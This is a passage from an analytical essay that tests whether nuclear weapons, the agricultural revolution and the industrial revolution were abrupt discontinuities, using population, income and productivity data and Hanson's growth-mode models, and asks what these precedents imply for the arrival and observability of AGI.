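Christiano stresses the role of physics in making nuclear weapons an abrupt advance. There are only a few kinds of stored energy, and the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is huge. A commenter on his post replied that the main bottleneck was refining the uranium and plutonium, and that the bomb would have arrived even more abruptly without that bottleneck.

The budget supports the commenter's claim about where the effort went. Ord divides the work into "insight", where a few talented people can make sudden progress, and "grind", where progress depends on money and labour. The plants at Oak Ridge, which mostly separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, took 60% of the money, and the plutonium plant at Hanford took 20%. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, took 4%. In 1939 Niels Bohr said that a bomb would require turning the United States into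 "one huge factory", and he later joked that the project had proved him right.

Much of this money was spent to get the bomb sooner. The project pursued several methods at once in case some failed. Boaz Barak's *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* (2023) points out that other countries later built bombs, or came close, for much less. After the war, small teams perfected centrifuges that separated uranium about 50 times more efficiently than the wartime methods. A slower project might therefore have cost far less, but its first bomb would still have been far more powerful than TNT.

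The size of the jump depended largely on physics and little on good engineering. Fat Man had the power of about 21,000 tons of TNT, so a relative effectiveness of 4,500 implies a weight of just under five tons. An equally powerful device ten times as heavy would have had a relative effectiveness of 450, still a jump of about 3,900 years on the exponential baseline. It would have had to weigh more than 10,000 tons to be no better than the best chemical explosive. Industry determined when the jump happened and whether the first device would fit into an aircraft.

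Early forecasts were also much more accurate about the physics of the bomb than about the industrial effort needed to build it. In 1941 a British government committee estimated that 10 kilograms of uranium-235 would explode with the power of 3,600 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb used about six times as much uranium and was about four times as powerful, so the estimate per kilogram was within a factor of two. But the committee expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, and the American plants cost more than 40 times that.

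### Would anyone notice AGI?

The first nuclear test, in July 1945, left no doubt that the bomb worked. This made the bomb an observable milestone, meaning that people could agree on whether someone had reached it. According to AI Snake Oil, AGI lacks both this observability and the bomb's immediate impact.

Recent events support the point about observability. OpenAI's contract with its investor Microsoft tied revenue and access to research to OpenAI reaching AGI, so in October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have done so. No such panel was needed to confirm that the atomic bomb existed. The companies replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates in April 2026, according to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026). Four months later OpenAI announced "the AGI era", and specialists disputed it, according to the headline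 of Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

Even with nuclear weapons, only the final step, a test, was easy to detect. In a 1949 report, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and in 1950 at the earliest. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* notes that the Soviet Union tested one within months. Secrecy could also reveal a project, as when Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists had disappeared from the journals. With AI, outsiders may not notice when a project is close to AGI, or even when it gets there. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this weakens proposals for countries to deter one another from building AI far beyond human ability, since each would have to know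 how close the others were.

The atomic bomb had some immediate strategic effects, but it changed the balance of power more slowly. Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima, though Ord thinks it unclear how much was due to the bombs and how much to the Soviet invasion of Manchuria. Stalin already knew of the American project, but he greatly expanded his own after Hiroshima proved that a bomb was feasible. Commenters on Christiano's post point out that the United States still had fewer than a hundred bombs in 1948, carried by slow bombers that Soviet fighters might have shot down. Copying a finished AI model is much faster than building a bomb, so the delay could be shorter for AGI, although every running copy needs computing hardware.

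### Which causes could recur in AI

AI has no known counterpart to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, which was the largest cause of the jump (Grace sees "no obvious analog"). Researchers could still discover a vastly better method, but they have no equivalent of the table of energy densities from which to infer that one exists.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared an intelligence explosion, in which AI becomes able to improve itself, to a nuclear pile going critical. Grace warns that this analogy concerns how fast one pile reacts, not how abruptly nuclear weapons entered the history of explosives. Chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions. Someone who finds the analogy convincing therefore has a reason to expect a feedback loop, but can't cite the 7,000-year jump as evidence for it. The analogy also fails below the threshold, because uranium below critical mass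 is useless as a bomb, while an AI system that can do only part of a researcher's job is already useful. Companies can therefore improve and sell AI gradually.

Spending could rise suddenly again, for instance if a government started a crash programme. The rise would be less of a break than in 1942, because AI companies already spend heavily. More money would probably make AGI arrive sooner, but the nuclear case gives little reason to think it would make the jump larger.

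Researchers might discover a powerful AI method late, when the computers needed to exploit it already exist, much as physicists discovered fission when the industrial economy was already large enough to build a bomb. The idea of AGI itself will not be new, since companies have been openly trying to build it for years. But researchers might be slower to realise what they had found than the physicists were. Barak notes that physicists could estimate a bomb's power with pen and paper before anyone had built one, whereas nobody can calculate in the same way what a future AI system will be able to do.

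## The agricultural revolution

Farming took thousands of years to develop, while physicists went from identifying fission to exploding a bomb in less than seven. Yet Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place farming on the highest of their three levels of change and nuclear weapons on the lowest. Whether farming was also a discontinuity depends on the metric, as it does for the bomb, and on the length of the historical period considered.

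### From wild cereals to farmland

*Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) reports that people lived mainly by hunting and gathering for more than 95% of the 200,000 years since our species appeared. They began to domesticate plants and animals for food 12,000 to 11,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended, and did so independently in at least 11 regions. The two main periods of domestication were 12,000 to 9,000 and 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. *Convergent evolution and parallelism in plant domestication* (Fuller, Denham and colleagues, 2014) puts the number of centres at perhaps more than 20.

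Fuller and colleagues distinguish cultivation (tending the soil and the plants in it), domestication (lasting physical changes in the plants) and agriculture (farming as a society's main economic activity). The key sign of domestication in cereals is that ripe ears no longer shatter and scatter their grains, so the plants depend on people for sowing. People who cut the stalks with sickles gather more seed from plants that don't shatter, and if they sow that seed, such plants become more common. Larson and colleagues report that archaeological remains of wheat, barley and rice suggest this process took 2,000 to 4,000 years. Some researchers had thought it could take as little as 100 to 200 years. Even if it took only 2,000 years, at a steady pace the share of non-shattering plants would have risen by only about 3 percentage points in a sixty-year life.

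The slow timetable has critics. *When half is more than the whole* (2022) questions how archaeologists classify shattering and non-shattering remains, and treats larger seeds as an improvement that came after domestication. Larson and colleagues themselves think squashes may have changed faster than cereals, because growers picked them one at a time and could choose the best.

But domesticated crops did not quickly lead to agriculture. In northern China, forests began to shrink about 5,000 years ago, millennia after domesticated millet had become widespread, according to Fuller and colleagues. People in eastern North America had domesticated several seed crops by 4,000 years ago, but did not prefer them to wild nuts until about 2,000 years later.

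Farming then spread slowly, as farmers migrated and hunter-gatherers took it up. It reached Scandinavia only about 6,000 years ago, according to *Estimating the relative importance of demic and cultural diffusion* (2018).

### Evidence from cemeteries

Nobody counted prehistoric populations, so researchers infer their growth from what people left behind. Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz (2004), in *Expected palaeoanthropological and archaeological signal from a Neolithic demographic transition*, used skeletons from European cemeteries. They calculated the share of the dead who were aged 5 to 19, leaving out younger children because their skeletons are often missing. A growing population has many young people, so a larger share of its dead are young. Farming reached different places at different times, so they dated each cemetery in years before or after farming arrived locally.

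In about the first 500 years of farming, the share of young skeletons rose from 16% to 27%. Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz estimate that population growth rose from −0.3% to 1.3% a year, a change they call the Neolithic demographic transition. *Testing the hypothesis of a worldwide Neolithic demographic transition* (2006) reports the same shift in 62 North American cemeteries, over 600 to 800 years. *When the world's population took off* (2011) interprets the rise in young skeletons as a sign that women had about two more births each.

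The European evidence from before farming is thin. The researchers began with 68 cemeteries but dropped those with fewer than 50 skeletons, because small cemeteries contained suspiciously many young people. That left 36, of which only three were from before farming. The estimate of 1.3% also has a margin of error of 1.07 percentage points.

Growth of 1.3% a year can't last, because it doubles a population every 54 years and would multiply it more than 600 times in 500 years. Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz think that deaths soon caught up with births, as diseases passed from livestock to people and spread between connected villages. Hunger may have contributed. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models a farming society that settles new land. At first food is plentiful, and birth and death rates stay constant, sometimes for a long time. Then food runs short, and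 deaths quickly rise, births fall and growth stops. If the model is right, the most abrupt change for early farmers was the end of rapid population growth.

### Evidence from radiocarbon dates

*Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2016) challenged the idea that farming sped up population growth. Larger populations leave more charcoal, bone and other datable waste, so the number of radiocarbon dates from a period roughly indicates how many people were alive. The researchers collected 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging, and corrected for the loss of older remains over time. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, this population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years. European societies that were farming or taking up farming grew at about the same rate, as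 did foragers in Australia. Zahid and colleagues concluded that the global climate or human biology, rather than how people got their food, controlled long-run growth.

How can 0.04% be compatible with the 1.3% from the cemeteries? The long-run rate depends only on the population at the start and the end:

long-run rate = ln(final population ÷ initial population) ÷ years

Populations with very different histories can have the same long-run growth rate. A population that grew by 1.3% a year for 54 years and then stayed level for 1,646 years would double over the whole 1,700 years, a long-run rate of 0.04% a year. A second population might grow by 1% a year for two centuries, reach about seven times its original size, lose 73% of its people in a famine and then stay level. It would also have doubled after 1,700 years. The Wyoming and Colorado data contain swings of this kind, in which the population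 grew or shrank over a century at more than ten times the long-run rate.

Zahid and colleagues also show that births and deaths must have nearly balanced. At the death rates of modern foragers, growth of 0.04% a year requires 4.11 births per woman, and 4.15 births would double the growth rate. An increase of two births per woman could therefore have lasted only if deaths rose almost as much.

In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) tested whether radiocarbon dates can reveal population booms and busts. Most foraging groups studied in recent times grew by 1% to 2% a year, and tax records suggest that the Sámi of northern Europe sometimes grew by up to 3% a year between crashes in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Tallavaara and Jørgensen simulated a forager population that rose and fell every 50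 to 100 years, drew 5,000 artificial radiocarbon dates from it and analysed them in the usual way. The swings mostly disappeared, leaving only the average trend. Foragers and farmers could therefore have had very different short-term histories and still have produced the same figure of 0.04%.

This weakens any conclusion about births and deaths, but not the finding that both groups grew equally slowly on average. A more direct problem for that finding is that radiocarbon dates may undercount farmers. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) estimates that farmers' sites held two to eight times as many people as foragers' sites. After adjusting for this, it finds major growth when farming arrived, followed by collapses across Europe. Zahid and colleagues checked their growth rate against independent estimates of world population, but Tallavaara and Jørgensen note that the prehistoric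 parts of such estimates are usually assumptions.

Newer work has not settled the question. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) finds that growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu changed considerably about a century after rice farming arrived. *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2024) uses a larger global database and finds a break in each of eight regions, including the Middle East about 10,440 years ago and Europe about 6,390 years ago. It also finds one about 2,300 years ago in Australia, where people were still foraging, so farming can't explain every break. The method assumes exactly one break per region and compares the data with straight lines. Steady exponential growth bends away from a straight line, so it could register as a break even if the growth rate never changed.

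Genetic data do not support the case that farming was a discontinuity. Miller, Manica and Amos (2018), in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, analysed more than 1,700 people's genomes and found no change in population size that matched the arrival of farming. Most of the changes they found were much older. *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* (2016) estimates that the population of eastern North America roughly doubled before people there domesticated plants.

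The evidence for local booms after farming arrived is fairly good, since it comes from both skeletons and radiocarbon dates, but there is only weak evidence that farming promptly brought a lasting break in the growth rate.

### Density, energy, health and settlements

Population density rose a great deal, but it is hard to say whether it jumped. If the two- to eightfold difference between sites also held for whole regions, farming doubled density one to three times, which would have taken 1,700 to 5,100 years at the foragers' long-run rate. If the rise took 500 years, it put density 1,200 to 4,600 years ahead of the earlier trend. If it took 2,000 years, a twofold rise was not a jump. The 100-year threshold for a large jump also means little on such a slow baseline, because a population that grows by 1% a year for five years makes about 120 years of progress, and foragers often grew that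 much.

Energy captured per person probably rose much less than energy captured per hectare. Farming produced more food from the same land, but the population also grew, so much of the extra food went to feeding more people. Draught animals and extra fuel would have increased the energy captured per person, though they did not all arrive with the first crops. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone include energy capture among the metrics whose trends clearly changed with the industrial revolution, and do not single out a similar change for farming.

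Health seems to have worsened with the shift to farming. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* (2016) attributes the rise in deaths to new diseases, contaminated surroundings, less breastfeeding, poorer diets and harder work. The evidence on stature is less clear. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) finds mixed trends in body size in the central Mediterranean, where the population rose from about 8,100 years ago and began to decline some 600 years later. Farming might count as a setback if health were the metric.

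Settlements also changed in stages. Some foragers already lived in permanent settlements when they began to cultivate plants, though Fuller and colleagues think cultivation more often began among mobile groups. In China, people founded villages at about the time their crops began to change, some 6,500 to 6,000 years ago, according to *Unravelling domestication* (2025). Bocquet-Appel and Dubouloz found that the number of enclosures (large communal earthworks that probably marked territory) in central and western Europe peaked 600 to 900 years after farming arrived. Cities and states came thousands of years after the first crops. They were new kinds of thing, so there is no earlier trend against which to measure a jump.

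### Choosing a timescale

A commenter on the essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) suggests how farming could have caused a break without any sudden event. The commenter divides a society's food into wild and farmed food. Suppose that wild food stays constant, while farmed food starts at 1% of the total and grows by a steady 0.2% a year. At first the total grows by only 0.002% a year. After about 2,300 years, there is as much farmed food as wild food, and the total is growing by 0.1% a year, fifty times as fast as at the start.

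Yearly measurements of the total would show no break, because its growth rate never rises by more than 0.006 percentage points in sixty years, but measurements taken every 5,000 years would show an almost flat line followed by a steep one. The analyst therefore has to choose a timescale (the length of history to cover and the spacing of the data) as well as a metric, a baseline and a threshold. The economist Robin Hanson uses a very long timescale and treats farming as one of a few growth modes, which are long periods of roughly constant exponential growth.

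The 2,000 years of cereal domestication take up two centimetres on a metre-wide chart of the past 100,000 years. Population growth of 0.04% a year adds about 2.5% in a sixty-year life, but it multiplies a population more than a hundredfold in 12,000 years. Growth must have been slower for much of the time before that. Zahid and colleagues calculate that at a constant rate of 0.04%, the billion people alive in 1800 would have descended from only a few individuals about 50,000 years ago, when the population was certainly larger.

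The cause of the faster growth is still disputed, because forager populations also grew faster for thousands of years and the climate had become warmer and more stable. But as Tallavaara and Jørgensen argue, a foraging population can't outgrow its supply of wild food for long, whereas farmers can raise the limit by clearing land and improving their crops. Farming was therefore one of the largest breaks in 100,000 years of population history, even though an early farmer would have noticed little beyond good and bad harvests.

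## The industrial revolution

The industrial revolution was the shift to machines, factories and coal that began in eighteenth-century Britain. Researchers can study it through written records of wages, rents, prices and harvests, whereas they have to infer the growth of early farming societies from skeletons and charcoal. Some English records go back to the thirteenth century, which makes Britain the best place to check how abrupt the change was.

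The usual metric is income per person, a country's output divided by its population and adjusted for inflation. *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy 2026) puts its growth in Britain at about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652. Growth then accelerated, settling by 1850 at about 1.02% a year, where it stayed until 1913. Income would double in about 990 years at the old rate and in 68 at the new one. This is a break in the growth rate without a jump in income, but the faster growth soon carried income far above the old trend. The gain between 1850 and 1913 would have taken about 910 years at the old rate. It took 63, so by 1913 income was about 850 years ahead of where the old rate would have taken it from 1850.

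The break was slow by the standards of a human life. The growth rate rose by less than one percentage point in two centuries, or about 0.3 points in an average sixty years. The rise was also unsteady. Economic historians who fit a trend line with several bends to the annual figures find growth of 0.03% a year before 1663, 0.84% until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that. If they are right, growth accelerated twice, in the 1660s and the 1820s, and most of the years usually called the industrial revolution fall in the slow period from 1707 to 1822.

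### Why the growth estimates came down

Historians used to think the take-off was much more sudden. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published figures in which industrial output and income per person both began to rise quickly in the late eighteenth century. Knick Harley and Nicholas Crafts revised these growth estimates downward in the early 1980s.

The main problem was how much weight to give the fastest-growing industries. Between 1770 and 1815 cotton output grew by 2,200% and iron output by 350%, while most other industries grew by 40% to 200%. An older index by Walther Hoffmann assumed that industries without data had grown as fast as the average of those with data, which in effect doubled cotton's share of industry from 6% to 12%. If everything except cotton had doubled in those 45 years, industry as a whole would have grown by 2.7% a year if cotton's initial share was 6%, but by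 3.4% if it was 12%. Deane and Cole made a similar mistake with overseas trade, and treated wartime export booms as a sign of better technology.

Harley pointed out that the famous industries made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing even in the 1840s. The rest included brewing, baking, leather and wool. He estimated that income per person grew by only 0.33% a year from 1770 to 1815 and 0.86% from 1815 to 1841. These estimates also implied that Britain had been richer in the mid-eighteenth century than historians had thought, so some of the growth must have happened earlier.

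To look for that earlier growth, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010) estimated annual output in *English Economic Growth, 1270-1700*. They found that income per person grew by an average of 0.20% a year over the period, though the growth came in bursts. This is almost three times the 0.07% that Clancy gives for 1252 to 1652, partly because it includes the fast growth of the late seventeenth century. Their later growth estimates for the industrial revolution were slightly higher than those of Crafts and Harley, but still showed no sudden take-off.

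Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the lower estimates assumed slow growth in services and other poorly recorded sectors and missed improvements in the quality of goods. Both errors would hide real growth. Wages are a partial check, but historians disagree about those too. Charles Feinstein's series shows only modest gains until the mid-1840s, while Gregory Clark's shows a sharp rise after 1800.

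### Productivity since 1250

Income can rise because people work with more land or machinery, or because they produce more with what they have. Economists call the second cause productivity growth. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated it for England from 1250 to 1870 using wages and population, which are among the best-measured series over such a long period. In its simplest form their method uses the equation

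ln(wage) = constant + ln(productivity) − α × ln(number of workers)

where α measures how strongly extra workers on the same land push wages down. If α is 0.5, for example, halving the population raises wages by 41%. The researchers attribute any further change in wages to productivity.

Plagues halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Higher productivity would have allowed the same number of people to earn more, so productivity can have grown little or not at all in between. Later in the seventeenth century, the country began to support more people at higher wages.

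Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity growth was zero until the 1590s, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. The first acceleration came almost a century before the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the Crown and which some economists credit with starting modern growth. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking instead at earlier developments, such as the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the expansion of trade.

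Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* describes a much sharper break, with efficiency growth rising from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within 50 years of 1800. The 1% rate is about twice the fastest rate in the newer estimates. The treatment of land makes a large difference. Bouscasse and colleagues let land's importance in production fall after 1760, and attribute much of the faster output growth to this change. When they hold land's importance fixed, they too find a much larger break in productivity, in 1810.

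Their series looks more believable than Clark's over the long run. Clark's shows English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, whereas theirs shows it rising by 95% between 1500 and 1850. But their method assumes that employers paid workers the value of what an extra worker produced, which is a strong assumption for medieval England.

### The date depends on the metric

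Other metrics changed at different times. The historian Ian Morris has estimated energy capture, the energy people obtain from food, fuel and other sources, for the most developed part of the West. His index of social development combines energy capture with the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology, and gives each of the four up to 250 points.

| Metric | Earlier record | Later record | When growth sped up |
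|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, England | No growth from 1250 to the 1590s | 2% a decade from 1600, 5% from 1810 | About 1600 and 1810 |
| Income per person, Britain | 0.03% a year before 1663 | 0.27% from 1707, 1.03% from 1822 | 1660s and 1820s |
| Number of patents, Britain | 0.54% a year before 1757 | 3.63% a year afterwards | 1757 |
| Total output, Britain | 1.3% a year, 1770–1815 | 2.2% a year, 1815–1841 | Early nineteenth century |
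| Energy capture per person per day, the West | 31,000 kilocalories in Roman times, 38,000 in 1800 | 92,000 in 1900 | Nineteenth century |
| Life expectancy at birth, England | Mostly 30 to 42 years until the mid-nineteenth century | High 40s by 1900, nearly 70 by 1950 | Late nineteenth century |
| Morris's index, the West | About 43 points at Rome's height, a score the West did not pass until the eighteenth century | 906 points in 2000 | Nineteenth century |

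Every row shows a lasting acceleration, but the dates span almost three centuries. Someone living in an English town in 1830 could have seen machines transform the cotton industry and still had no reason to expect to live longer than his grandparents.

Total output grew faster than income per person because the population was growing too. Even so, Rinehart (2026) reports in *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* that output grew by only 2.3% a year in the strongest period, the mid-nineteenth century. That rate was remarkable compared with earlier centuries, but it is close to the 2.2% that the United States averaged from 2000 to 2025.

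Morris's index looks the most dramatic, partly because of how he built it. He scored each component against the highest level reached by 2000 and added up the scores. Weapons and information technology improved so much in the twentieth century that their earlier levels are close to zero on this scale, and even a long period of steady percentage growth would look flat. *How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* makes the same point about graphs of human progress in general, and adds that poor measurement could hide slow growth in the distant past. But the scale can't explain the break in British income, because the percentage growth rate rose there.

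The industrial revolution might not be a discontinuity when measured against a different baseline. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reaches no firm conclusion, but reports that the industrial revolution is almost exactly on trend in a crude plot of world output against its doubling time.

### Escape from the limits of land

Why did the faster growth last? The leading explanation is that land stopped holding the economy back. In the simple model that Bouscasse and colleagues start from, output per worker is

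productivity × (land ÷ workers)^α

England's supply of land is fixed, so adding workers leaves less land for each. If α, which measures how much output depends on land, is 0.5, doubling the workforce cuts output per worker by 29% unless productivity rises. If α is 0.1, the loss is only 7%. An economy that depends less on land can therefore sustain both a growing population and rising incomes. The St. Louis Fed's *From Ye Olde Stagnation to Modern Growth in England* (2023) contrasts the medieval pattern with the period from 1650 to 1850, when England's population and income per person both tripled, raising total output ninefold.

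Before people used coal on a large scale, most of their energy came from land, as food for workers, fodder for animals and wood for fires. Coal came from underground, and steam engines turned its heat into motion. The best evidence that this freed the economy from its dependence on land is that rents rose only modestly after about 1750. Population, wages and the stock of capital all grew quickly in that period, as *Explosive growth from substitution* points out, so land should have become scarcer and far more expensive to rent. The modest rise suggests that producers had found substitutes for land.

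The same essay contrasts this with the agricultural revolution, which it describes as an equally large gain in productivity that left people just as dependent on land. It suggests that AI could one day reduce the economy's dependence on labour the way coal reduced its dependence on land.

Steam engines were too rare to explain the first part of this change. They added about 0.01 percentage points a year to growth between 1760 and 1800, compared with about 0.4 points after 1850. Coal was already important for heating homes and workshops, but James Watt's engine took most of a century to have its full effect on the economy.

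Machines also needed buyers, and according to Robert Allen's well-known account, high wages and cheap coal gave British employers a reason to develop and install labour-saving machinery. *Fighting for Growth* (Voth, Caprettini and Trew, 2026) supports the labour part of this account. More than 10% of men served in the armed forces during the Napoleonic Wars, and places that lost more men to recruitment adopted more labour-saving machines. Places short of workers might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also looked at naval recruitment, which depended on how easily warships could reach the nearby coast. The result suggests that labour scarcity caused the adoption of machines. The effect also appears to have been larger where mechanical skills were abundant, so high wages may not have been enough on their own.

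*Labor shortages and industrial advancement* (Smith, 2026) reports that the machines were largely for farming. This is useful evidence about why a technology spread, but less useful for explaining why inventors kept producing new ones. A single machine, however good, raises output once and then stops adding to growth. Growth can stay at 1% a year only if improvements keep coming, and the faster rise in patents after 1757 suggests that they did.

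### Why earlier growth faded

The improvements that followed earlier inventions had usually stopped. Watermills, the horse collar and the printing press each changed the work it was made for, but none led to continuing advances across the economy. When productivity stopped rising, population growth gradually used up the gains, because more people had to share the same land.

Population growth could take a very long time to bring wages back down after a burst of progress. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that a doubling of real incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. At that pace, the extra growth alone would take between 120 and 230 years to double the population. Wages could therefore stay high for several generations, a period historians sometimes call a golden age. After 1760, population growth put even less pressure on wages because land lost its importance.

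The Black Death caused a jump in income per person without any technological progress, because it killed almost half the population and left more land for each survivor. The trend growth of income per person was about 0.03% a year both before and after it. The industrial revolution did the opposite, raising the growth rate without a sudden jump in income.

Before the industrial revolution, the economy often shrank after good years. Britain's long-run growth later improved partly because the economy shrank less often and by less, even when the good years were no better than before. Average long-run growth of 0.07% can therefore include large swings from year to year, which matters for judging how much growth accelerated.

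### Fifteen times faster, or 2.8% a year

Forecasters who think AI could make the economy grow by more than 20% a year often cite the industrial revolution. The annual growth rate of British income per person rose about fifteenfold, from 0.07% to 1.02%, so they argue that another tenfold acceleration should not seem absurd. People in the 1700s would have found the coming growth just as hard to believe.

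Clancy thinks the comparison is misleading. Ten times the long-run average was only 0.7% at the start of the industrial revolution, and the economy often grew by more than that in a single year. Ten times today's average would be far outside the normal range. He therefore measures the acceleration against the standard deviation of annual growth, a measure of how much growth typically varies from one year to the next:

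size of the acceleration = (new growth rate − old growth rate) ÷ old standard deviation

equivalent growth today = current growth rate + size × current standard deviation

Suppose, for illustration, that the standard deviation was 4 percentage points before the industrial revolution and is 2 points now, and that rich countries currently grow by 2% a year. The British acceleration of 0.95 points would then equal about 0.24 standard deviations. A shift of 0.24 standard deviations today would add about half a point, taking growth to 2.5%. Clancy's calculation from the historical data gives about 2.8% for the richest economies, which is noticeably faster than today but far below 20%.

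One problem with using annual variation as the yardstick is that errors in medieval data make growth look more variable than it was. If half of the variance in the example came from errors, the true standard deviation was 2.8 points instead of 4, and the modern equivalent rises from 2.5% to 2.7%. For the modern equivalent to reach 20%, the true standard deviation would have to have been about 0.1 points, which is impossible in an economy that depended on the harvest.

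A more serious problem is that the industrial revolution changed growth for generations, while a bad harvest mostly affected a year or two. A poor year followed by a normal one produces a large fall and then a large rise in annual growth, but hardly changes the average over fifty years. If all the old variation had been temporary in this way, the standard deviation of fifty-year average growth would have been only 4 ÷ 50, or 0.08 points, and the acceleration would have been about 12 times that. If shocks today have permanent effects, the modern standard deviation is 2 ÷ √50, or 0.28 points. An acceleration 12 times that size would add 3.4 points, taking growth to 5.4%. This is an extreme case, since plagues affected incomes for a century or more, but it shows that Clancy's method could give a considerably higher answer if it used long-run averages.

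The fifteenfold ratio is even more sensitive to the choice of baseline. It falls to about five with the 0.20% growth that Broadberry and colleagues found for 1270 to 1700, and rises to 34 with the 0.03% trend before 1663. If growth was originally zero, the ratio is infinite. By contrast, the difference between the old and new rates stays between 0.8 and 1 percentage points. Adding that difference to 2% growth gives about 3% a year, which is close to Clancy's figure but doesn't use the standard deviation.

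Both calculations weaken the argument from precedent, but neither sets an upper limit on future growth, because the variability of medieval harvests has no obvious connection with what a new technology can do. Britain's growth rate rose by one percentage point over two centuries, so anyone forecasting 20% growth needs a reason to expect a much larger change, such as a technology that removes a limit on today's economy as coal removed the limit set by land.

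## World output: separate steps or one accelerating curve

Britain's growth rate clearly broke with its past, at least in a record that starts in 1252. In a record that covers the whole world for 12,000 years or more, the same acceleration can look like one of several separate steps or the steep end of a smooth curve.

The metric here is gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year. Robin Hanson divides its history into separate growth modes, so the farming and industrial revolutions both count as breaks. The economists Michael Kremer and David Roodman use a single hyperbolic curve on which growth keeps speeding up, so neither revolution has to count as a break. Roodman's threshold for a break is whether output at a given date was higher than nearly all the values his model would have predicted from earlier data.

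### Where the ancient figures come from

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so economists reconstruct it from population. Hanson uses a series by DeLong (1998), who worked out how income per person had varied with population growth since 1820 and assumed the same relation held earlier. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year. The ancient output figures therefore contain almost no information beyond the population figures.

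Those population figures are poor. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, found that most are educated guesses and that many are small adjustments to older guesses, so agreement between data sets is weak evidence that they are accurate. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas is the most common source, based their estimate for the time before 10,000 BC partly on the population density of modern gorillas. HYDE is a database that mostly follows the atlas, and its compilers put the uncertainty at 10% for 1800, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 95% for 10,000 BC.

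Errors of this size could hide an acceleration or make one appear where there was none. In Kremer's data, population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate seems to have doubled long before industrialization. But this depends on the estimate of 170 million people in AD 1. With 255 million, the two rates would be 0.042% and 0.047%, and with 290 million, which is still within HYDE's margin, growth would have slowed slightly.

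Newberry thinks the best available data show two lasting changes in population growth, around the start of farming and the industrial revolution, but only one in income per person. He adds that the changes in population growth need not mean anything special happened at those times, because a smoothly accelerating curve also looks flat at first, then gently sloping, then steep.

### Hanson's growth modes

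Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted three exponentials to world output since two million BC. His revision of May 2000 gives these figures for the version he prefers:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Growth compared with the previous mode | When it became the largest part of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | – | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 250 times faster | 4856 BC |
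| Industry | 6.3 years | About 140 times faster | 2020 |

The last row looks wrong, since world output has never doubled every 6.3 years. The explanation is in how Hanson combines an old mode *x* with a new mode *y*:

output = (*x*^a + *y*^a)^(1/a)

If *a* is 1, the two modes add up. The higher *a* is, the sharper the switch between them. The best-fitting value is 2.4 for the switch to farming and 0.094 for the switch to industry. Hanson suggests that farming displaced foraging because both needed the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other. In this model, the shift to industry was about half complete in 2020, and growth should keep rising towards nearly 12% a year.

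Hanson's simplest explanation for why the faster modes did not start earlier is that each needs an economy of a certain size, density or level of technology. Once a mode is possible, it starts in a small sector and eventually determines how fast the whole economy grows, as in the earlier example of wild and farmed food. Science may have been such a sector. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

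Hanson then estimates how fast output would grow after another transition like the earlier ones. He adds a third comparison, the growth of animal brains before humans, which was about 150 times slower than growth in the foraging mode. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

This narrow range is misleading. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, and it matched the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%). With that fit, the same method gives a next doubling time of between about three weeks and four years. The date of the next transition is even less certain. Hanson's preferred model puts it anywhere from 1976 to 2120, depending on what he assumes stays constant between modes. When he fitted that model only to pre-1900 data, it gave almost the same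 doubling time for industry but put the transition 40 years later.

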